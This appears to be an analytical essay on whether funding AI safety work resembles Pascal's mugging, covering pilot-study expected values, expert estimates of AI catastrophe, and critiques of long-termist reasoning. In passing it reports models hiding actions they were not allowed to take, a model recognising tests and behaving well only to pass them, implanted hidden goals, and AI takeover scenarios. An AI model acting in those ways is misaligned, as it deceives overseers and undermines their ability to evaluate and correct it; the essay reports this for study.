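A simple calculation shows why this is hard to answer. Suppose you allow one chance in a million that your reasoning about the mugger is badly mistaken, and a 1% chance that he is honest if it is. Your overall probability that he is honest is then at least one in 100 million. If you then saw a hole in the sky, and this was a billion times likelier if he is honest, the odds that he is honest would rise to about 10 to 1, which seems sensible. But even without that evidence, one chance in 100 million of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth far more than five dollars. So anyone who could be persuaded by the hole in the sky seems committed to paying the mugger without seeing it.

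Yudkowsky accepts that his position is inconsistent, and blames this on people's inability to see everything that follows from their own beliefs. A mathematician might think a theorem has a 50% chance of following from some axioms, then see an intermediate step and raise this to 91%, even though the axioms haven't changed. In the same way, seeing the sky open could show Yudkowsky that he had made a mistake, but being asked to imagine it does not. This is a believable account of how people learn, but it isn't yet a rule that anyone could program into an AI, because it doesn't specify how surprising the evidence has to be before the AI should reconsider its starting probability. Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his proposal is underspecified.

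*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* favours paying a mugger who first tears open the sky, but it also gives a reason to refuse one who only makes promises. Muggers carry guns instead of bananas because people hand over money at gunpoint. Similarly, paying anyone who makes a big enough promise gives other people a reason to make such promises, while paying only those who can tear open the sky doesn't attract ordinary frauds. One commenter objected that attracting frauds would hardly matter if there were even a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives. The objection is fair, and the policy doesn't solve the mugging for someone who values lives without limit. But it is good advice for a research funder, whose stakes are limited. Asking for early results before paying gives applicants a reason to produce results instead of more promises.

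### What a pilot study is worth

Suppose a research project costs 10 and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit of 150, with both measured in the same units. Its expected value is

(0.05 × 150) − 10 = −2.5

so the funder should turn it down. Now suppose the researchers can first run a pilot study that costs 1. We'll call a project good if it would succeed with full funding and bad if it would fail. If 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones pass the pilot, the possibilities are as follows.

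| | Passes the pilot | Fails the pilot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Bad project | 9.5% | 85.5% | 95% |
| Total | 13.5% | 86.5% | 100% |

Of the 13.5% of projects that pass, 4 percentage points are good, so a pass raises the chance of success to 4 ÷ 13.5, or about 30%. A failure lowers it to about 1.2%. If the funder pays for the full project only after a pass, the expected value is

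(0.04 × 150) − (0.135 × 10) − 1 = 6 − 1.35 − 1 = 3.65

With the pilot, the funder expects to gain 3.65 instead of losing 2.5, even though the idea is no better and success is worth no more. The pilot costs 1, and the funder sometimes abandons a good project, which reduces the expected benefit by 1.5. But the funder avoids the full cost 86.5% of the time, which saves 8.65 on average.

The pilot also makes it reasonable to try less promising ideas. It lowers the chance of success the project needs to break even from 6.7% to about 1.8%. But the pilot has to distinguish good projects from bad ones. If 48% of bad projects passed instead of 10%, nearly all of the gain would disappear.

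A pilot can be useful even when the full project already looks worth funding. The funder expects the $1 million project on hidden aims to prevent the equivalent of 1,000 deaths. Suppose a $100,000 pilot had the same pass rates as the one above, and the funder spent the $1 million on the safe grant if the project failed the pilot. The expected total would rise to about 1,180, after subtracting the 50 deaths that the safe grant could have prevented with the pilot's $100,000.

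Bostrom's mugger doesn't offer a pilot, but one wouldn't help Pascal. If the mugger tried to produce one happy day as a demonstration, with the same pass rates, and failed, Pascal's probability would fall to about two-ninths of what it was. The promised 10<sup>18</sup> days would still be worth about 22 days in expectation, and the wallet is worth only one, so by his own reasoning Pascal should pay anyway. A trial is useful only if some result would change the decision, and an ordinary failure won't change it when the stake is large enough.

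Research funders could make the same mistake. If they counted Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> future lives as the benefit of a project, they could justify continuing it after almost any number of failed pilots. The option to stop is therefore most useful to a funder who limits the stake or compares the project with other ways of protecting the same future.

### Two research teams that changed course

Researchers sometimes revise a long-term bet. For years, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic mainly tried to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them down into parts that people could interpret. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned towards research that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

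Lindsey reports that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into words have shown more promise. But the team also had reasons to change its priorities that were unrelated to these results. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so bad behaviour is becoming harder to catch by reading what they write. Some models have also tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic needed to investigate why. The team might have changed its priorities even if the older research had gone well, so we can't treat this as a simple case of a project failing its pilot.

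*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the translation tools. A language model represents its internal state as long lists of numbers called activations. The tool uses one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the better the pair scores in training.

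A good score doesn't prove that the descriptions are useful to people, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on a task much like our funder's project. AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than the comparison methods. A funder could ask for a small trial of this kind within months.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction a year earlier, and is more specific about which results led to it. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something people can recognise. The researchers judged their designs mainly by how accurately a few features could reproduce the original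 activity. The designs improved, but after six months the team had learned little about whether the method would be useful, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. The designs would probably have improved whether or not the method was useful, so the improvement was evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The team learned more when it gave the method practical tasks. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The method also did poorly at making models forget things. It was better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal in one model. The team decided that the method was useful but that the field was putting too much effort into it, and cut back its own work on it. It now tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before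 looking for a task that can test what the researchers think they have found.

### Misleading results

The pilot calculation assumes that the funder knows how often good and bad projects pass, but the funder may be badly wrong about both. Google DeepMind's researchers report that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, so the result was less of a success than it looked. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's ability to recognise tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

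Our funder's project could go wrong in a similar way. The test might identify every practice model with a hidden aim because it detects traces of the method the outside group used to implant those aims. It could then miss an aim that arose in ordinary training. A pilot would be more informative if several groups implanted the aims using different methods and didn't tell the researchers how.

Early results can also favour research that is easy but unimportant. *The Field of AI Alignment* gives the example of two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows, realises she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the truth. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of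 the field will work on problems that produce quick results, whether or not solving them would make AI safer.

The essay assumes that most alignment researchers are in Bob's position, and many of them would disagree. But the example illustrates a real weakness in funding by stages. Bob's results show that he can make progress on his problem, and a funder may mistake this for evidence that the problem matters. If he would have gotten the same results whether or not debate could ever make a powerful AI safe, they are not evidence about the benefit. The funder has to judge the benefit separately, and may sometimes need to support someone like Alice for longer than her early results seem to justify.

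A pilot can also lead a funder to abandon a good idea. Early interpretability researchers found almost no easily understood neurons in the last layer of an image model called InceptionV1. This helped persuade much of the field that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, and that researchers would need methods such as sparse autoencoders to untangle them. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. The neurons were hard to understand because of faults in InceptionV1's design, and weak research tools made the problem worse. In a model with a better design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

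Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend partly on what counts as interpretable. If the hypothesis is right, the field gave up too early on studying neurons directly. Giving up too early can remove most of a pilot's value. In the earlier calculation, the expected gain would fall from 3.65 to 0.85 if only 40% of good projects passed instead of 80%. A funder can reduce this loss by recording why it stopped a project and reconsidering the decision when better tools arrive.

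### Research with no early results

Some alignment research gives a funder very little evidence of progress until it is nearly finished. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory, wants to explain how neural networks behave in a mathematical language that a computer could use, even if no human could understand the explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, one of its researchers criticises the group's earlier work for having "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress or deciding when its methods were good enough.

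In 2025 ARC adopted a test. Suppose we want to know how often an AI model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes is hopeless if they are very rare. For example, if a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so measuring it directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples. Someone who understood this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

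ARC's test is whether its methods can use a network's structure to make estimates at least as accurate as sampling, in about the same computing time. Anyone can run both methods on the same network and compare the errors. ARC reported that one of its methods had matched sampling on simple networks with random weights, although it was still completing the proof. It had made partial progress on a network with one trained layer, and had no solution yet for networks that reuse the same weights at every step. ARC later said that the test had given it many concrete problems, and that solving some of them had clarified its overall plan.

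A funder can now learn something from ARC's work before it is finished, though perhaps not much. A network with random weights has none of the structure that training creates, so a method could succeed on random networks and still fail on a real AI system. Even a perfect estimate would be only as good as the program that decides which outputs count as catastrophic, and a clever enough AI might fool that program. ARC acknowledges this problem and has separate plans for it.

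A funder can find out whether early results will be informative by asking the researchers beforehand what would make them less confident. In the pilot example, the chance of success rises to 29.6% after a pass and falls to about 1.2% after a failure. If we weight these by how often each happens, the average is the original 5%:

(0.135 × 0.296) + (0.865 × 0.0116) ≈ 0.05

With any evidence, the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average out to the probability beforehand. If researchers give a project a 5% chance of success and a failed test wouldn't lower that estimate, a passed test can't raise it, so they can't treat good results as support for the project and explain away all the bad ones.

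A project with no early results isn't necessarily Pascalian. You usually can't take back a bet on a horse halfway through the race, but the bet may still be a good one. Without early results, though, you lose the protection of being able to stop. In the pilot example, success would need to be worth at least 200 if the funder had to pay the full cost at the start, but only about 59 with the pilot. Paying in full at the start would also leave the funder no chance to correct its first estimate of the odds before spending the money.

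A project is closer to Pascal's mugging if its supporters would find a reason to continue no matter what the results were, even the final ones. The funder would have no way to learn that it was wrong, and the case for funding the project would always rest on how much was at stake. Coefficient Giving has a rule against funding a project when it can't tell what success would look like, which should exclude most projects of this kind. The rule would still allow a ten-year project that produced nothing useful until the last year, as long as everyone had agreed at the start how to judge the result.

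## From the risk of catastrophe to the difference one grant makes

A funder deciding whether to spend $1 million on reducing AI risk needs two probabilities. The baseline risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens if the funder does nothing. The difference-making probability is the probability that the grant changes the outcome. People who work on AI risk often say that it can't be a Pascal's mugging because many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more, far above the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. But that 5% is a baseline risk, and a funder could accept it and still doubt that $1 million would change anything.

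### Large payoffs and small probabilities

Two years after describing the mugging, Yudkowsky (2009) complained in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* that people were too quick to see Pascal's wager in other arguments. He had suggested that humanity might have an infinite future if our model of physics is mistaken, and that losing such a future would outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. He often heard the same question about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. A patient might gain a thousand years of life, and critics took the size of that benefit as a sign of bad reasoning.

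Yudkowsky thinks the wager fails for other reasons. He thinks the Christian God is exponentially improbable, and that other, equally improbable gods would punish the same choice. He says critics of cryonics check neither its probability nor whether opposite payoffs balance it. They reason that because the payoff is large, the argument for cryonics would work even if the probability were tiny, and they conclude that the probability must be tiny. That conclusion is a mistake, because an argument that would work with tiny odds may not depend on the odds being tiny.

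This removes a bad reason for calling AI risk work Pascalian, but it doesn't show that the odds are good. Cryonics is also a simpler case, because the chance that it works is roughly the chance that paying for it gets you revived. The chance of an AI catastrophe can be very different from the chance that a particular donation prevents one.

### A team of five

In 2015 Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement, used numbers to argue for work on AI safety. He wrote that most people who do this work think their chance of affecting the outcome is low but real, like a voter's, or like an extra researcher's chance of speeding up a cure for malaria.

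As an illustration, he listed what such a person might believe. There is a 10% chance that humanity will create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, within 100 years. There is a 30% chance that the problem of making it safe can be solved if people work harder and start earlier. Five suitable people who spent their careers on the problem would raise the odds of solving it by 1% of that 30%. The team's chance of making the difference is then

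0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. Divided equally, that is about one in 17,000 for each member. Wiblin pointed out that no enormous payoff appears anywhere in the calculation. He thought it quite reasonable to find the numbers too optimistic, or to wonder whether the work might do harm, but said that critics should then argue for those views instead of talking about muggings.

Some readers replied that advocates had invited the comparison, because Bostrom had argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than billions of present lives. Wiblin accepted that people had made this argument, but denied that it was the main or best reason for doing the work.

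Wiblin's figures also show how the difference-making probability can fall while the baseline risk rises. When he wrote, he thought five more people would increase the field's total effort by 20%. Suppose superintelligence is now 90% likely, but the field has 1,000 people, so five more would add only 0.5%. If their effect shrinks in proportion, each has about one chance in 74,000 of making the difference. That is less than a quarter of Wiblin's figure, even though superintelligence is nine times as likely.

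### What experts say about the baseline risk

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high answers. Other questions about similar outcomes had medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

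The figure depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people who were asked almost the same question before an event at Harvard. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. The two surveys of researchers are compatible, since someone can think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about how people are misusing AI today.

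Several prominent researchers gave higher figures in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes this figure and objects that no data support such numbers.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in a series of lectures in Toronto that November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that you or I could no more stop them than we could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview that appears in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026),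 he said that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

These estimates describe different events over different periods. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, but it might not kill everyone, so a funder who counts deaths has to allow for survivors. Forecasters give smaller disasters even higher probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave a 70% chance. But an event of that size could leave almost all of the world's 8 billion people unharmed.

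Even if the researchers' median of 5% were a thousand times too high, the baseline risk would still be one in 20,000, well above Lewis's threshold of one in a million. That would nearly settle the dispute about AI if the baseline risk determined whether a bet was Pascalian.

### God's coin

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), doesn't settle whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging. Thornley asks us to imagine everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails.

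Suppose a coin flip will decide whether 10 bajillion people go to hell, and heads will save them. A stranger in a dark alley says that he can make the coin land heads, and will do it in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that he is telling the truth. When you say that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a 50% chance of happening.

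His reply shouldn't persuade anyone. The 50% is the probability of hell without his help, but you doubt that he can help. Your payment makes a difference only if he is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, which has a probability of one in 2 bajillion. With 10 bajillion people at stake, you would still save five from hell in expectation, so the usual calculation favours paying, just as it did for Bostrom's Pascal. The stranger's offer would still be a mugging if the threat were instead an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and he offered to deflect it by magic.

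We can write the relationship as

difference-making probability = baseline risk × share of that risk the action removes

In Thornley's story, the baseline risk is 50%, and the share of it that your wallet removes is one in a bajillion. The share can't be more than 1, so a tiny baseline risk guarantees a tiny difference-making probability. If an asteroid has one chance in 100 million of hitting us, no defence can have a better chance than that of saving us. But the difference-making probability can also be tiny when the baseline risk is large, because the share might be close to zero. Raising the baseline risk from 1% to 50% makes an action 50 times as likely to make a difference if the share stays the same, but the increase is smaller if the share falls, as it may if a likelier catastrophe is also harder to prevent.

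Thornley doesn't conclude that AI risk work is a mugging. He thinks a reader's chance of preventing a catastrophe is high, or at least high enough, because the outcome is still undecided and most readers are within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is a reason to expect better odds than the stranger's, but Thornley doesn't give a figure, and an acquaintance might not pass the message on. If each of four people had a one-in-20 chance of being persuaded and persuading the next, the message would get through one time in 160,000, and the recipient would still have to prevent the catastrophe.

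### What society can do

One commenter replied that people usually cite the high baseline risk in arguments about policy. A sceptic may agree that governments could greatly reduce the risk if they tried, but suspect that the catastrophe is a fantasy that seems important only because the stakes are so large. Evidence that the risk is high counters that suspicion.

Thornley agreed that this version of the argument works. It assumes that if the risk is high, society has a good chance of reducing it, which he thought safe enough to leave unstated. But he had mostly heard the argument used to reassure individuals who feared they were being mugged into working on AI safety. To reassure them, the argument has to assume that if the risk is high, one person has a good chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is much more doubtful.

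Christiano's estimates show that the risk of catastrophe can be much larger than one grant's effect on it. He hopes the risk of an AI takeover is below 50% because governments may slow AI development, though he thinks it would still be exceptionally high. Suppose slowing development would cut the risk from 50% to 40%. Governments that decided to slow it would then have a one-in-ten chance of preventing a takeover. A campaigner with a one-in-100,000 chance of bringing about that decision would have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a takeover, although both face the same baseline risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, so such a decision isn't far-fetched.

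Our funder has more money than most campaigners but far less power than a government, so it can't use the government's one-in-ten figure to justify a $1 million grant.

### When small contributions add up

Another commenter argued that the objection doesn't apply to actions with tiny individual effects when enough of them together make a large difference. In a modified version of the story, a huge number of people can each hand over a wallet, and together their payments are certain to make the coin land heads. If everyone refuses because their own payment is so unlikely to matter, they all face a 50% chance of hell. Similarly, if 10,000 people working on AI each reduce the risk by one in a million, together they reduce it by one percentage point.

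As with the million small donors to a single project, it would be odd to call the whole effort sensible but each part a mugging. But this reply assumes that the contributions add up. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that any AI safety research could work, and that if it could, the 10,000 people already doing it would be enough. Their combined chance of success is then one in a million, and hiring another 10,000 wouldn't improve it. Likewise, if the original mugger has no magic powers, giving him more wallets won't help.

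So it matters why each person's chance is small. The total can still be large if the work is divided among many people, but not if the whole approach is probably hopeless. There is some evidence that AI safety research isn't hopeless. For example, the tool that helped AI agents investigate a misaligned model shows that such research can work, though only on present systems.

The commenter also accepted that a group's decision isn't quite the same as each member's. If 9,999 people will do the work anyway, the last person is choosing whether to add one chance in a million. Someone who maximises expected value has no difficulty with this, because the group's benefit is the sum of its members' benefits. But someone who ignores small probabilities may want the group to go ahead yet see no reason for any particular member to take part.

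### Four steps from the grant to the outcome

We can estimate the probability that the funder makes a difference by listing what has to happen after it pays for the test for hidden aims. The researchers have to succeed. The test has to be needed, meaning that it would reveal a dangerous model and nobody else would have invented an equivalent in time. AI developers then have to adopt it, and its use has to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The figures below are invented, except for the 5%, which the funder's staff estimated.

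| Step | Probability if the earlier steps have happened | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The test works | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| It is needed and nobody else would have found it in time | 10% | 1 in 200 |
| Developers adopt it | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| It decides the outcome | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

As a single calculation, this is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0001

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, developers might ignore 95% of all proposed tests but be much more interested in one that works and that they need. If the list omits a step, such as developers acting on what the test reveals, the result will be too high. It will be too low if the list omits other ways the grant could help, such as training researchers who later solve a different problem. The funder also has to subtract any chance that the project causes a catastrophe.

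Errors in the four figures also multiply. If all four are twice as high as they should be, the true chance is one in 160,000. If all four are ten times too high, it is one in 100 million. The estimates that Kokotajlo cited for one additional theoretical researcher cover almost the same range.

A chance of one in 10,000 is a hundred times higher than Lewis's threshold, but it may be too high to believe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the grant would save 800,000 lives in expectation, while the staff estimated 1,000. The last three steps imply that a working test has one chance in 500 of saving everyone, so it would save 16 million lives in expectation, rather than the staff's 20,000. Each of those steps looks reasonable, but together they make the grant 800 times as valuable as the staff thought.

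The baseline risk gives another reason for doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. A grant that lowers it by one in 10,000 removes a thousandth of the risk. If the effects of such grants simply added up, a thousand of them would eliminate the risk at a cost of $1 billion, which would be remarkably cheap. According to Patel, Christiano gives each existing approach, taken alone, at most a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The funder should therefore recheck its 10% and 20% figures before relying on the result.

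### One in 100,000 for $1 billion

The funder could also start with the whole field and work down to one grant. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate what $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety could achieve. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence. Experts tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1% to 10%, and Greaves and MacAskill take 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure. They think that $1 billion would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. This gives

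0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one chance in 100,000. They intend it as a lower bound and consider much lower figures unreasonable, though Thorstad thinks such estimates are far too high.

If we divide the $1 billion evenly into a thousand grants, each grant of $1 million has one chance in 100 million of preventing the catastrophe. With 8 billion lives at stake, it saves 80 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. The safe grant prevents 500 deaths for the same money, so a funder who counts only people alive now should prefer it. Greaves and MacAskill also count future people. Even on the most cautious of their three estimates, 100 trillion future lives, the long-shot grant saves a million lives in expectation.

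The figure of 80 holds only if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Greaves and MacAskill also include other disasters they consider as bad as extinction, such as a dictator using AI to rule permanently. If half of the people alive would survive on average, the grant saves only 40 lives in expectation.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that $1 million prevents the catastrophe | Expected lives saved among 8 billion |
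|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, divided evenly | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| The funder's original estimate | 1 in 8 million | 1,000 |
| The lower bound, with a baseline risk of 5% instead of 0.1% | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| The four-step calculation | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |

The highest estimate in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. If the four-step calculation uses a baseline risk of 10%, that is 100 times Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%. The other factor of 100 comes from the share of the risk that $1 million removes, which is one in 1,000 in the four-step calculation and one in 100,000 in theirs. Surveys of AI researchers could at best settle the baseline risk, and people who agreed on that might still disagree by a factor of 100 about the value of the grant.

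Greaves and MacAskill had also noticed the difference between society and individuals that came up in the discussion of Thornley's post. Like Lewis, they don't think it's fanatical to act on odds better than one in a million, so they defend spending $1 billion of society's money on a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They are less sure about individuals. If effects are proportional to spending, a $10,000 donation has a one in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, and hardly any everyday decisions depend on odds that small. The closest example they can find is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they admit that people may wear seatbelts for other reasons. They are inclined to trust our judgement about society and distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities.

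### What the even division assumes

Dividing the $1 billion evenly assumes that each $1 million does a thousandth of the good. This can be true even if research does no good until it solves the problem. Suppose the field will solve the problem once its spending passes some threshold, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within the $1 billion. Each $1 million then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pushing spending past the threshold. As with votes in an election, nearly all contributions turn out to have made no difference, but nobody can tell beforehand which one will be decisive.

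The division is misleading if the threshold is more likely to be near the full $1 billion, as it might be if researchers need an expensive computing facility before they can do anything useful. Suppose the full $1 billion still has one chance in 100,000 of preventing the catastrophe, but the benefit grows with the square of spending. The first $1 million then provides a millionth of the total benefit, so its chance of preventing the catastrophe is one in 100 billion and it saves less than a tenth of a life in expectation. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of spending, the first $1 million provides about 3% of the total. Its chance is then about one in 3 million, and it saves about 2,500 lives in expectation, five times as many as the safe grant.

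Greaves and MacAskill think the benefit of each extra dollar probably falls as spending rises, because sensible funders pay for the best opportunities first. This suggests that the next $1 million does more good than the average $1 million of the next $1 billion, but also that the remaining opportunities get worse as a field grows. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that focused on AI risk, and it was spending less than $30 million a year on it. In 2025, it planned to spend more than that on a single call for proposals. Another $1 million may therefore achieve less now than it would have in 2021, unless newer AI systems have made better experiments possible.

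The even division also assumes that every project is average. The funder knows more than that about the test for hidden aims, and can use the four steps to judge whether it is better than other projects. But the further the result is from the average, the more evidence the funder should want for it. Karnofsky's method of adjusting estimates would give a figure between the four-step result and the average. If the funder gave equal weight to the logarithms of one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, it would arrive at one in a million, or 8,000 lives in expectation. Equal weights would be arbitrary, though, and the average project's chance may be higher than one in 100 million, because Greaves and MacAskill's figure is a lower bound rather than their best guess. The grant beats the safe one as long as its chance of preventing the catastrophe is above one in 16 million.

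## Whether the odds claimed for AI risk work are supported

Nobody has measured the probabilities that decide whether the funder's grant is better than the safe one. When critics say that such figures lack evidence, defenders of work on existential risk sometimes reply that the figures needn't be right, because the stakes are so high that even a 1% chance that the future is as large and as fragile as they think would justify the work. The philosopher David Thorstad named this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" and criticised it in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism.

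The gambit begins when a critic objects that a claim about the future is implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. The defender then gives the claim a modest probability and argues that the stakes are high enough to take it seriously, without answering either objection directly.

One of Thorstad's examples comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who supposes in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future lives has a 0.01% chance of being right. That leaves 10<sup>48</sup> lives in expectation, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would save 10<sup>28</sup> of them. The blogger then imagines our descendants finding a way to double the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of this would raise the expected population far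 above 10<sup>52</sup>. Bentham's Bulldog admits that any specific probabilities here are "handwavy". The second step is uncomfortably close to the mugger's offer, because the imagined population is so large that almost any probability above zero would give the same answer.

### Why the largest estimates need a time of perils

The dispute is mainly about the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that civilisations acquire the means to destroy themselves before they learn to control those means, and that the civilisations that survive become relatively safe.

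Humanity is very unlikely to have a long future unless the risk of extinction falls. If that risk stayed at 20% per century, our chance of surviving another million years would be about one in 10<sup>969</sup>. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates how this affects the value of preventing a catastrophe.

Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. If we survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* ÷ *r*. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*, so the action is worth

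(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The initial level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. That would be an enormous achievement, but worth far less than 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value instead of a tenth. If every century has the same value but the risk is cut by a tenth in every future century, the benefit is still only five-ninths of one century's value.

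The benefit of reducing this century's risk is much larger if the danger soon passes. The table gives Thorstad's figures, in centuries of human life, for cutting that risk from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

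Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life probably follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is about 4 in 10<sup>36</sup>, and the person would do better to enjoy the time they have.

The largest estimates therefore depend on the period of danger being short and the period after it being almost completely safe. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them inconclusive. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community. But some countries already have more than 15% of the world's population, so he thinks uniting all countries could make survival only a few times more important to such a country's government than it is now, or perhaps 20 times more important for a country with 5%.

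Another is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame new technologies. It also assumes that societies will spend the best possible amount on safety.

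The third is that we might settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, and total existential risk at one in six. A machine that had taken control of the Earth could probably also defeat a colony on Mars.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth reason, that advanced AI could end the danger. This matters because many people who work on AI risk expect it to. In a 2022 comment quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page about the *time of perils*, Carl Shulman suggested that AI systems with the right aims could block threats from those with the wrong ones, and could enforce the same treaties for billions of years. If he is right, preventing an AI catastrophe might also end the dangerous period. But nobody has kept a policy in force for even 10,000 years, so the claim rests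 on theory.

A temporary fall in the risk would not be enough. Thorstad points out in a forum comment about his work that the risk might fall sharply but rise again from time to time. If a 20% risk of extinction returned once every 100 centuries, humanity would last about 50,000 years on average, even if every other century were perfectly safe.

### The naming game

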